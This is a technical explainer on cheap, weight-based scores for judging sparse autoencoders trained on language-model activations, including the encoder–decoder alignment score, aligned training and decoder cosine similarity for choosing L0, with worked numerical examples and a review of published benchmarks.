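# Scoring a trained sparse autoencoder without retraining or ablation

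## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it costs to judge one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to try to break that activity into parts a person can understand. At each layer, a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model has far more concepts to represent than the list has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, which works because few concepts are present at once. An SAE is meant to recover those directions by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection, called the dictionary.

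Each unit in the SAE's hidden layer is a latent, and each latent contributes one vector to the dictionary. Dictionaries range from a few thousand latents to tens of millions, and some latents may be useless. The usual ways to identify them involve training another SAE, having a language model evaluate the latents, or experimenting on the network. Other scores need less compute because they are calculated from the SAE's weights or from a log of when its latents fire.

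### The equations

Let x be an activation with n entries, and let the SAE have m latents, with m much larger than n. In its basic form the SAE computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Row i of W_enc is the encoder row of latent i. The encoder takes the inner product of this row with x and adds a bias, and the ReLU function replaces a negative result with zero. What is left, z_i, is the strength with which the latent fires. Column i of W_dec, written d_i below, is the latent's decoder column, the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires. The decoder bias b_dec supplies whatever all activations have in common. (Some versions subtract b_dec from x before encoding, among them the one that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.)

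Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the firing strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers want to keep L0 small, the average number of latents that fire on one input, but a count has no useful gradient, so they penalize the sum instead. This penalty also reduces the strengths of latents that should be firing, a side effect known as shrinkage.

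Later designs change the activation function, partly to avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input and zeroes the rest, which fixes the number of active latents in advance and makes the penalty unnecessary. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. BatchTopK SAEs switch to JumpReLU after training, with a single threshold for all latents, so that the result for one input doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

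The basic loss has a loophole that matters for anything computed from the weights. Take one latent in a ReLU SAE, multiply its encoder row and encoder bias by a positive number c, and divide its decoder column by c. Its contribution to the reconstruction becomes

(c z_i)(d_i / c) = z_i d_i

which is what it was before. The penalty, however, has changed. A latent that fires at strength 4 through a column of length 1 could equally well fire at strength 1 through a column of length 4, and its share of the penalty would drop from 4 to 1 with nothing any sparser. Rajamanoharan and colleagues close the loophole by holding every decoder column to length one. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead multiply each firing strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, which makes the penalty indifferent to c. Either way, the length of an encoder row means little until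 one knows how the decoder was scaled. TopK is a slightly different case. It compares latents with one another, so rescaling a single latent can change which ones win, and only a rescaling that all latents share is harmless.

### No answer key

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) points out that a language model's true features are unknown, so even if training has gone well, nobody can check the SAE's dictionary against them. The traditional substitute is to measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the dictionary matches the features the network uses.

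*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) gives the limiting case, an SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of which may fire at a time. This SAE can have a decoder column for every possible activation, so it can reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1. But it is then a lookup table and explains nothing, because its latents don't represent parts that recur across activations.

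A real SAE is nowhere near that limit, but the pressure toward sparsity also causes a failure called absorption at ordinary sizes. For example, an SAE might have one latent for "mammal" and another for "pig", and both should fire on a sentence about pigs. Because every pig is a mammal, the SAE can add the mammal direction to the pig latent's decoder column and let the mammal latent fire only on other mammals. This lowers L0 without making the reconstruction worse, but the "mammal" latent no longer fires on pigs, which nobody would guess from its name.

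Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found the mismatch in practice using *SAEBench*, a public suite of eight SAE evaluations. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka design, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK at a given sparsity, but did best on most of the tests of whether latents keep separate concepts apart.

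Sparse autoencoders are hard to judge partly because "good" has several meanings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes four: whether the SAE recovers a known underlying structure, whether descriptions of its latents make correct predictions, whether the latents correspond to computations the network performs, and whether they help with some task. None of these implies the others. A score that takes little compute might track one and be useless for the rest, so a claim that it measures "quality" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

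### What the evaluations cost

It helps to sort evaluations by what one must have in hand to run them.

| What it needs | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's weights | Inner product of a latent's encoder row and decoder column; cosines between decoder columns | No training, no forward passes |
| Weights and recorded activations | L0, firing rates, mutual information | One forward pass of the network over sample text, reusable for every SAE at that layer |
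| A second SAE or a language-model judge | Maximum cosine similarity; autointerpretability score | A full training run, or at least two model calls per latent |
| Interventions on the running network | Recovered loss, ablation, steering | New forward passes for every edit |

Scores from weights alone take little compute. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about two billion pairs of decoder columns, and a GPU can get all their cosines from one large matrix multiplication, done in blocks. Checking whether a latent ever fires on real text requires recorded activations, and latents that fire rarely require a lot of them. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead only after 10 million tokens without a firing.

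The compute needed to train a second SAE varies widely. Brzozowski and Chung trained each of theirs on 50 million tokens, which took about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU. Karvonen and colleagues used 500 million tokens per SAE, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion to train a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. A method that requires one more SAE is therefore a minor inconvenience at the smallest of these scales but impractical for most people at the largest.

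Interventions take a lot of compute because they require many edits. Ablating each latent of a 65,536-latent dictionary separately on 100 passages would take about 6.5 million forward passes, although each can start at the edited layer. Published benchmarks avoid this by testing only the latents relevant to a few chosen concepts. Karvonen and colleagues report about 65 minutes per SAE on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, plus 107 minutes of setup that can be reused for further SAEs. Their timings are for dictionaries of 16,000 latents and exclude RAVEL, one of the eight tests. At that rate, 200 SAEs would take nine days. This is feasible for a laboratory, but most latents would still have no score of their own.

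Recovered loss is an odd case. One runs the network on some text, replaces the activation at the SAE's layer with the reconstruction x̂, and lets the network carry on to predict the next token. The score is

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the prediction loss of the untouched network, H* the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, the SAE recovers 97.5% of the loss. Splicing is an intervention, so recovered loss belongs in the last row of the table. Yet it needs only three passes over the text however large the dictionary is, and for the same reason it gives one number for the whole dictionary and no information about any latent in it.

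The number also overstates the SAE's quality, because setting an activation to zero damages the network so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### The costly tests

Ablation removes a latent's contribution and lets the network continue. The careful way to do it is to edit the original activation and not the reconstruction, since swapping in the reconstruction would also throw away whatever the SAE failed to capture, and the two effects would be impossible to tell apart. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the general edit as x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z), where z′ holds the changed firing strengths. For the ablation of one latent this reduces to

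x′ = x − z_i d_i

and the experimenter then measures how far the network's output moves. Steering goes the other way and adds a multiple of the decoder column, x′ = x + α d_i, to see whether the output shifts toward the concept the latent supposedly stands for. The two can disagree. Karvonen and colleagues observe that pushing on a few important latents may be enough to change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, whereas ablation removes the concept only if one has found all of them.

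RAVEL is a more elaborate intervention. The experimenter runs the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the firing strengths of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the network. If the SAE separates a city's attributes, the network's output should now put Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended attribute and success at leaving the others unchanged. A training procedure selects the latents to copy, so the score depends partly on how well that procedure chooses them.

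SAEBench's unlearning test also acts on the running network. It sets latents that fire mostly on biology text to negative values and measures how much accuracy the network loses on questions about dangerous biology. It allows only settings that leave the network's performance on unrelated subjects almost intact.

Sparse probing involves no intervention on the network. For a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, it selects the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a simple classifier on them and measures its accuracy on new examples. High accuracy with k = 1 shows that a single latent predicts whether the concept is present, but not that the network uses that latent.

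Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) are harder to place. In SCR, one trains a classifier on biographies in which, say, all the professors are men and all the nurses women, so that it picks up gender along with profession. One then ablates the latents most associated with gender and checks how much better the classifier does on a balanced set. The score is the share of the possible improvement. TPP starts with a separate classifier for each of several classes, ablates the latents tied to one class, and subtracts the average damage to the other classifiers from the damage to that class's own. Both tests involve ablation, and people often describe them as causal. But the ablation happens in recorded activations, and what it changes is the verdict of a classifier that the experimenter trained. The language model never runs on the edited activation. SCR and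 TPP therefore show whether information about a concept sits in a few latents, which is a weaker thing than showing that the model acts on those latents. (Chanin doubts that either is reliable even for the weaker purpose.)

The test for absorption has changed in a similar way. In a spelling task, a classifier trained on the network's activations detects the first letter of a word, and the test counts how much of that signal comes from latents other than the main ones for the letter. The original version also required that ablating these substitute latents affect the network's spelling. Karvonen and colleagues dropped that requirement because in later layers the letter information has already moved to another token, so ablation at the original token does nothing. Their benchmark instead uses geometry, measuring how far a latent's decoder column points along the classifier's direction.

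For the autointerpretability score, a language model writes a short explanation of a latent based on passages that make it fire. A judge model then receives the explanation and a shuffled set of new passages, and predicts which ones make the latent fire. In SAEBench, the score is the judge's accuracy across 1,000 latents per SAE, with 14 passages per latent, ten of them chosen at random. If none of the random passages made the latent fire, a judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, so a score of 0.8 would be only about 0.09 above that baseline.

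Maximum cosine similarity (MCS) is the cosine between a latent's direction in one SAE's dictionary and the most similar direction in a second, usually larger, dictionary. Computing it requires no judge and no text once the second SAE exists. The rationale is that a direction produced by two separate training runs is less likely to be an accident. Brzozowski and Chung cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which as few as 30% of the latents in large SAEs recurred across independent runs. Recurrence is only indirect evidence, however, because the same mistake can occur in both runs.

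### How to tell whether a cheap score works

Correlation measures how well a quick score agrees with a slow one, and the result depends on which measure is used. Pearson's r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two scores order things. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the slow test sorts latents into a good group and a bad group. It is the probability that a random latent from the good group has a higher quick score than a random latent from the bad group, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

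Suppose five latents have ablation-free scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and ablating each one changes the network's output by 1, 3, 2, 4 and 40 units respectively. The scores rank the latents correctly except for one swapped neighbouring pair, so Spearman's ρ is 0.90. Pearson's r is only 0.74, because the last latent's effect is far off any straight line through the others. If an effect of 3 or more counts as large, the score ranks the large-effect latent above the small-effect one in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. The square of r gives the share of variation explained, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the more compute-intensive score.

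Scores from the first two rows of the table could stand in for those in the last row in two ways. Within a single SAE, a score could identify the latents that change what the network does. Across several SAEs, the average score could rank them in the same order as the tests in the last row. A score could do either one and fail at the other. For example, it might find the best latents in every SAE but still be useless for choosing between SAEs if its typical value depends on how they were trained.

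## The case that a good latent's encoder and decoder match

People use a latent's encoder row to detect a concept and its decoder column to steer with it. If the latent stands for one concept, the two vectors ought to have something to do with each other. Brzozowski and Chung turned this intuition into a number, the alignment score:

a_i = w_i · d_i

Here w_i is the encoder row of latent i and d_i is its decoder column. The scores of all the latents form the diagonal of the matrix W_enc W_dec. Gemma 2 2B activations have 2,304 entries, so scoring 65,536 latents takes about 150 million multiplications, which is very little work for a GPU.

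Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that a latent with a score near 1 is sound, and that one with a score near or below zero is an accident of training that nobody will be able to interpret. (Paulo and Belrose use the phrase "alignment score" for something else, the average cosine between the matched latents of two SAEs, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025).)

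### Where the target of 1 comes from

Consider an SAE with one latent, no biases and no sparsity penalty, trained on a single activation x. Perfect reconstruction requires

x = ReLU(w · x) d

The right-hand side is a multiple of d, so x = αd for some positive α. Substituting this gives αd = α(w · d)d, so w · d = 1.

The score a_i is a kind of gain. If an activation consists only of α units of a latent's decoder column, the latent fires at strength a_i α. A score of 1 gives the correct strength, α, and a score of 0.5 gives half of it. At a score of 0, the latent doesn't respond to the direction it writes.

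Real SAEs have biases, and these move the target. With an encoder bias b, the firing strength is aα + b, and setting this equal to α gives

a = 1 − b/α

A negative bias, which keeps a latent from firing on weak matches, therefore raises the ideal score above 1. If b = −1 and α = 4, the ideal is 1.25. The sparsity penalty lowers it. For a decoder column of length one, the loss (α − z)² + λz is smallest at z = α − λ/2, so the ideal score becomes a = 1 − (b + λ/2)/α. If b = 0, λ = 1 and α = 4, the ideal is 0.875. A latent fires at many different strengths, and no single value of a is ideal for all of them unless the two effects cancel, so the target can't be made much more precise than "near 1".

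The derivation also depends on there being only one latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all activations lie along one line and a TopK SAE may use two or more latents at a time, infinitely many SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. The active decoder columns of one such SAE can be almost perpendicular to those of another.

Suppose an SAE has two latents with decoder columns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and both encoder rows are (5/6, 0). The activation (6, 0) makes both latents fire at strength 5, and their contributions add up to exactly (6, 0), but each latent has an alignment score of 0.5. A single latent with row and column both equal to (1, 0) would give the same reconstruction with a score of 1. The usual penalty would favour the single latent because it reduces the total firing strength from 10 to 6, but a TopK SAE with k = 2 has no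 such preference built into its training.

### The evidence, and how much of it comes from dead latents

Brzozowski and Chung computed the score for three SAEs that other people had trained: one on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, one on layer 25 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, and a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In each case the histogram has two peaks, with many latents well aligned and a substantial fraction scoring near zero. They say this holds for all modern SAE designs, but three SAEs aren't enough to establish that. Two peaks are useful because any cutoff between good and bad latents would be arbitrary if the histogram had a single smooth hump.

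To test whether the low peak contains the bad latents, they used older ReLU SAEs, which Logan Riggs described in 2023 and which were small enough to compare with a larger dictionary. On an SAE for the MLP (feed-forward) activations in layer 2 of a small Pythia model, the alignment score correlated with MCS at r = 0.65 and with the autointerpretability score at r = 0.32, with Gemma 3 27B as the autointerpretability judge.

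Squaring these correlations gives a shared variance of about 42% with MCS, which is substantial, and 10% with autointerpretability, which is weak. Noise in the judge's scores could be hiding a stronger relation with autointerpretability. As a rough guide, two normally distributed quantities that correlate at 0.32 put a random pair of latents in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

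Dead latents could account for much of this correlation. A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so its encoder and decoder vectors stay roughly where they were when it died. If they started out random, their inner product is close to zero, because random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Its decoder column will match nothing in a second SAE except by chance, and a judge has no firings to explain. Dead latents would therefore do badly on all of these measures, which is enough to produce a large correlation.

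An invented example shows how much dead latents can raise the correlation. Suppose a fifth of the latents are dead, with an average alignment score of 0 and an average MCS of 0.2, while the live ones average 1 and 0.7. Suppose also that within each group both quantities have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are uncorrelated. Across all latents, r is then 0.63. A fifth is realistic, since Brzozowski and Chung found roughly that share in their own standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. So r = 0.65 might mean that the score predicts which live latents recur in another SAE, or only that it separates dead latents from live ones. Brzozowski and Chung mark the dead latents as black dots in the autointerpretability plot, but they don't give the correlation for live latents alone, which would help distinguish these two explanations.

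Latents that fire very rarely raise a similar problem. In *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, Templeton, Batson and Henighan describe a cluster of them that took up most of the capacity of Anthropic's early wide SAEs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated that work, noticed that their encoder rows all pointed in nearly the same direction, even across random seeds, while their decoder columns looked random. A fixed row and a random column are usually nearly perpendicular, so these latents probably belong to the low peak too. Matching encoder rows would give them a high MCS and matching decoder columns would give them a low one, so the correlation between alignment and MCS depends partly on which vectors are matched.

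The alignment score is a good detector of dead latents only if the encoder and decoder started out unrelated. Gao and colleagues initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each row begins as a copy of its column. With columns of length one, every latent then starts with a score of exactly 1, and one that dies early may keep a score close to that. Counting firings detects dead latents directly, though it needs recorded activations and the alignment score doesn't.

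Paulo and Belrose offer some indirect evidence that a latent's encoder and decoder vectors belong together. They matched latents across SAEs that differed only in their random seed, once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns. The cosines were higher where the two matchings picked the same partner, and usually low in both where they picked different ones. A latent that recurs therefore tends to recur with both of its vectors. But dead latents would produce the same pattern, and because the matchings compare each vector with its counterpart in the other SAE, they don't test whether a latent's own row and column point the same way.

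None of this evidence involves the network's output. Brzozowski and Chung don't ablate individual latents or steer with them, so we don't know whether the latents with high alignment scores are the ones that affect what the network does.

### Inner product or cosine

Multiplying the encoder row by a positive number c and dividing the decoder column by c doesn't change their inner product. It doesn't change their cosine either, because both vectors keep their directions. Brzozowski and Chung prefer the inner product because it is immune to this rescaling, and they argue that the cosine wouldn't capture the symmetry, but the cosine is equally immune.

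The real difference appears when only one of the two vectors changes. If one doubles a latent's encoder row and bias but leaves its decoder column alone, the latent contributes twice what it should. The inner product doubles, and the cosine stays the same. The two are related by

a_i = ‖w_i‖ ‖d_i‖ cos θ_i

where θ_i is the angle between row and column. Reconstruction puts a requirement on the product as a whole, and many different angles can satisfy it. That is why the inner product has a target value and the cosine has none.

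If two latents have decoder columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the columns overlap with a cosine of 0.6. To recover both firing strengths exactly, the encoder rows must be the rows of the decoder matrix's inverse, which are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Each row has an inner product of 1 with its own column and 0 with the other. The rows have length 1.25 and the columns have length 1, so the cosine between each latent's row and its column is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

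Replacing each encoder row with a copy of its decoder column makes the encoder worse, yet both cosines rise to their maximum of 1 and both inner products stay at 1. Suppose the activation is (2, 0), which is two units of (1, 0) and nothing else. The inverse rows return strengths of 2 and 0. The copied rows return 2 and 1.2, because (2, 0) overlaps with (0.6, 0.8), so the reconstruction is (2.72, 0.96) instead of (2, 0).

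### Why the two vectors should sometimes differ

The main objection to requiring a latent's encoder row and decoder column to agree goes back to early work on SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that the trained encoder rows were not copies of the decoder columns. Where several latents had similar columns, their rows were offset in a way that reduced crosstalk. Nanda concluded that the decoder column is the better guide to what a latent stands for, because the encoder row has to avoid interference as well as detect the feature. Bussmann and Leask follow his advice in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* and compare latents only by their columns.

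This is a good objection to the cosine but a much weaker one to the inner product. In the example, the inverse rows cancel the interference completely and still score 1, because the component each row adds to cancel it is perpendicular to the column and so doesn't change the inner product.

But a real SAE has more latents (m) than the activation has entries (n), so no exact inverse exists. If every latent responded with a gain of 1 to its own column and 0 to all the others, W_enc W_dec would be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m, but W_enc W_dec can't have a rank above n. Some overlap always remains, and the encoder has to suppress it with negative biases and the ReLU (or with the competition in TopK). Negative biases move the ideal score away from 1.

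O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that because of this same shortage of dimensions, an encoder made of one linear layer and a nonlinearity can't always recover the right firing strengths. Their theorem assumes that there are more features than dimensions, that at most K features are present at once, with K at least 2, and that there are enough dimensions to work out, in principle, which ones are present. In a small experiment with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time, they also trained encoders directly on the true strengths. Networks with a hidden layer consistently did better than the SAE encoder.

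A latent can therefore have a poor encoder row and a good decoder column. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, the SAE's encoder got the strengths partly wrong even where the SAE had recovered the true dictionary well. Recomputing the strengths by optimisation, with the dictionary held fixed, made them more accurate and improved the reconstruction. In such a case, a low alignment score would count against a latent whose decoder column is fine for steering.

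In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) generated data from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs on it with different seeds, using a version of TopK that allows negative firing strengths. The dictionaries agreed well, with an average cosine of 0.94 between matched columns, but the sets of latents that fired on the same input had an overlap of only 0.49 (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either). The overlap rose to 0.91 when they kept the same dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a slower search algorithm.

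They also tried an encoder that refines its answer over five steps. On the synthetic data, this encoder and a penalty on overlapping columns together brought the overlap to 0.997. On activations from Pythia 160M, switching to the five-step encoder lowered the overlap from 0.53 to 0.38, although it improved reconstruction. So it isn't clear that more capable encoders would solve the problem for real networks.

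Absorption is a less favorable explanation for rows and columns that differ. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an online post, describes an SAE trained on four mutually perpendicular features, so there was no interference to cancel. Absorption appeared anyway, and tying the encoder to the decoder removed it. In the discussion under the post, the author cited this result in reply to the interference argument, saying it shows that rows and columns can drift apart without improving the representation.

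The arithmetic of absorption shows how little the alignment score can do about this. Let p be the direction for "mammal" and q a perpendicular direction for whatever is particular to pigs, both of length one. An SAE with absorption can have a mammal latent with row p − q and column p, and a pig latent with row q and column p + q. For a mammal that isn't a pig, the activation is p, and only the mammal latent fires. For a pig it is p + q, and only the pig latent fires. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases. The alignment scores are

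(p − q) · p = 1 and q · (p + q) = 1

so both latents look ideal, even though the mammal latent is silent on pigs. The cosine is 0.71 for each, which makes it a candidate for detecting absorption. Unfortunately it also falls when rows lean away from their columns for the healthy reason. In both examples the rows are the exact inverse of the columns. The difference is that the features themselves overlapped in one case, and in the other the SAE created the overlap, which nobody can tell from the weights alone.

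### Encoding the reconstruction a second time

A fuller check is to run an activation through the SAE, feed the reconstruction back into the encoder, and compare the two sets of firing strengths. In *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Fumero (2026) argued that this consistency matters because even a perfect reconstruction with the right dictionary doesn't guarantee the right firing strengths. Fumero's theory gives an upper bound on the error that reflects the overlap between decoder columns and the level of sparsity, and a lower bound that comes from instability in going back and forth between encoder and decoder. Fumero proposed a training penalty for this inconsistency and reported better recovery of the strengths on synthetic and real data.

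As a score for a finished SAE, the check needs recorded activations but no further run of the network. It is also easy to see how it relates to the alignment score. On the second pass, the value that latent i has before the ReLU is

a_i z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · d_j) z_j + w_i · b_dec + b_i

where z_i and z_j are the strengths from the first pass. The alignment score is the coefficient in the first term. The sum contains the interference from the other latents that fired, in the proportions in which they actually fire together, and this is what the alignment score leaves out.

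For the decoder columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the copied rows turned the activation (2, 0) into strengths of 2 and 1.2. Encoding their reconstruction gives 2.72 and 2.4. The inverse rows give 2 and 0 both times. Comparing the strengths from the two passes therefore shows that the copied rows are the worse encoder, even though they scored perfectly on both the inner product and the cosine.

But an SAE that reconstructs an activation perfectly passes automatically, because it encodes the same activation twice. The mammal and pig latents pass, and so would a giant lookup table. A dead latent also passes, because its strength is zero both times. The check is useful for finding interference that the encoder fails to cancel, but it doesn't test whether the latents mean anything.

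### Forcing the score to 1

Brzozowski and Chung's main proposal is to stop measuring alignment and impose it. In aligned training, each encoder row is

w_i = A_i + [(1 − A_i · d_i) / ‖d_i‖²] d_i

Training adjusts the free vector A_i, and the formula adds the multiple of the decoder column d_i that makes the resulting encoder row's inner product with d_i equal 1. For example, if d_i is (0.6, 0.8) and A_i is (1, 0), their inner product is 0.6. The formula adds 0.4 times d_i, so the row becomes (1.24, 0.32), whose inner product with d_i is 1. Training can still adjust the part of the row perpendicular to d_i to cancel interference.

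Weight tying, the older and stricter way to make the two vectors agree, removes that freedom by making every row a copy of its column. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* records that one of the two early teams tied the weights and the other, Anthropic's, did not. When Brzozowski and Chung tried tying on SAEs with 16,384 latents, it reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse. Aligned training improved both measures, as one would expect if rows need to differ somewhat from their columns.

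They trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 to 65,536 latents on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, mostly on 50 million tokens. Reconstruction improved for ReLU SAEs at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tried. Dead latents fell from about 20% to almost none in the smallest ReLU SAEs, and a longer run of 500 million tokens gave similar results. Aligned training also worked with p-annealing, a method that gradually replaces the usual penalty with one closer to a plain count of active latents. About 73% of latents stayed alive with p-annealing alone, and nearly all did with both methods.

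Brzozowski and Chung describe the elimination of dead latents as structural, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, because the encoder bias is still free and a sufficiently negative bias will silence any latent. The low count they observed may not hold for much larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents, about 250 times as many as in the largest aligned SAE, by combining the transposed initialisation with an extra loss term that trains the dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error. A latent that fires also isn't necessarily interpretable, and Brzozowski and Chung give no autointerpretability scores for their aligned SAEs.

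The paper measured stability by comparing the decoder columns of SAEs trained from different seeds. With 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, aligned TopK SAEs resembled each other more than standard ones did, from early in training onward. The paper's explanation is that the constraint stops the encoder from rotating independently of the decoder. That can't fully explain the result, because the constraint fixes only one number per latent, and an encoder row with 2,304 entries can still move in 2,303 dimensions. If the effect is real, it must come from how the constraint changes the course of training.

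The length of training matters here too. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, and found that reconstruction had stopped improving by epoch 20 while the match between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. A comparison after a short run could therefore pick up a difference in learning speed that would later disappear. Such figures also need a baseline. The final average cosine was 0.73, but random dictionaries of the same kind would have scored about 0.30.

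On spurious correlation removal, the aligned SAEs with 65,536 latents beat the standard ones at all sparsity levels on Pythia 160M. On Gemma 2 2B, the standard SAEs were slightly ahead up to an L0 of about 110, and above that the aligned ones led by a growing margin. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE must be more selective about which latents fire. Their Gemma result suggests the opposite, since more latents fire at a higher L0. Chanin's doubts about this benchmark are another reason not to rely on it.

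An SAE can be more stable across seeds and still score lower on this benchmark. In experiments on Pythia 160M, Nelson and colleagues found that allowing negative firing strengths raised the overlap between seeds from 0.40 to 0.63 but lowered the score for spurious correlation removal from 0.38 to 0.33. They point out that the test removes a latent by setting it to zero, which may favour ordinary TopK SAEs, where zero clearly means that the concept is absent.

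If aligned training works as well as the paper reports, that would be evidence for the constraint, but not for using the score to rank the latents of an ordinary SAE. In an aligned SAE, the score is 1 for every latent, good or bad, so it can't rank them. The cosine still varies. It equals 1/(‖w_i‖ ‖d_i‖) and falls as the angle between the encoder row and its decoder column grows. In the two-column example, where the encoder is an exact inverse of the decoder, the cosine of 0.8 is the sine of the 53-degree angle between the decoder columns, so it can be computed from the decoder alone.

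## The case that decoder directions reveal quality

Some scores use the decoder columns and ignore the encoder. One kind compares the columns with each other, on the theory that latents overlap more when they mix several concepts. Another multiplies each column by the network's output weights to see which words the latent makes more likely.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, make the case for comparing columns. Their score is the decoder pairwise cosine similarity:

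c_dec = [2 / (m(m − 1))] Σ_{i<j} |cos(d_i, d_j)|

This is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of columns. It is 0 if all the columns are perpendicular and 1 if they all lie along one line.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use decoder directions to look for the right L0. They argue that there is a correct value, the true average number of features present in the network at once, and that an SAE trained far from it learns the wrong directions. Most researchers instead treat L0 as a free choice, where a lower value gives more sparsity but worse reconstruction.

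### Why a wrong L0 mixes features

Suppose two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each have length one. In 40% of cases the activation is f₁ alone, in another 40% it is f₁ + f₂, and otherwise it is zero. The correct decoder columns are f₁ and f₂. But if only one latent may fire at a time, this dictionary misses a feature whenever both are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. Replacing the second column with (f₁ + f₂)/√2 reduces the error to zero and raises the cosine between the columns from 0 to 0.71.

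Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for a TopK SAE with perpendicular features, no biases and an encoder that copies the decoder. If some inputs contain more than k features, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. Tilting an active latent's decoder column slightly toward a feature that is present but left out of the top k always reduces the error, so training will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

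They saw this happen with five features in 20 dimensions, each present 40% of the time, where one feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE trained at the true L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE, which started from the correct solution but was trained at an L0 of 1.8, mixed some of the first feature into the columns for the other four. It mixed in a negative amount when the correlation was negative and nothing when there was no correlation.

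The proof doesn't account for this pattern, because it predicts a positive tilt for any two features that sometimes occur together, whether or not they are correlated. The difference probably comes from the decoder bias, which the proof leaves out. A bias can add the average amount of a feature to every reconstruction, so a latent only has to correct for cases where that feature is more or less likely than usual. If so, negative mixing should be common in language models, because most concepts are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the hypothetical example of a French poetry latent with a small negative Harry Potter component.

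An L0 that is too high also does harm, because it lets the SAE use several latents where one would be enough, as in the earlier example with two latents.

### Finding the right L0 with c_dec

The main test on synthetic data used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs at a range of L0 values with five seeds, and c_dec was lowest at 11. Every latent was wrong at an L0 of 5, but many were still right at 18. The SAE trained at 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary held to the same L0, so choosing by reconstruction would have selected the wrong dictionary.

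The minimum stayed roughly in the right place when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped. When the SAE had only 25 latents, the minimum of c_dec moved as expected to near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once.

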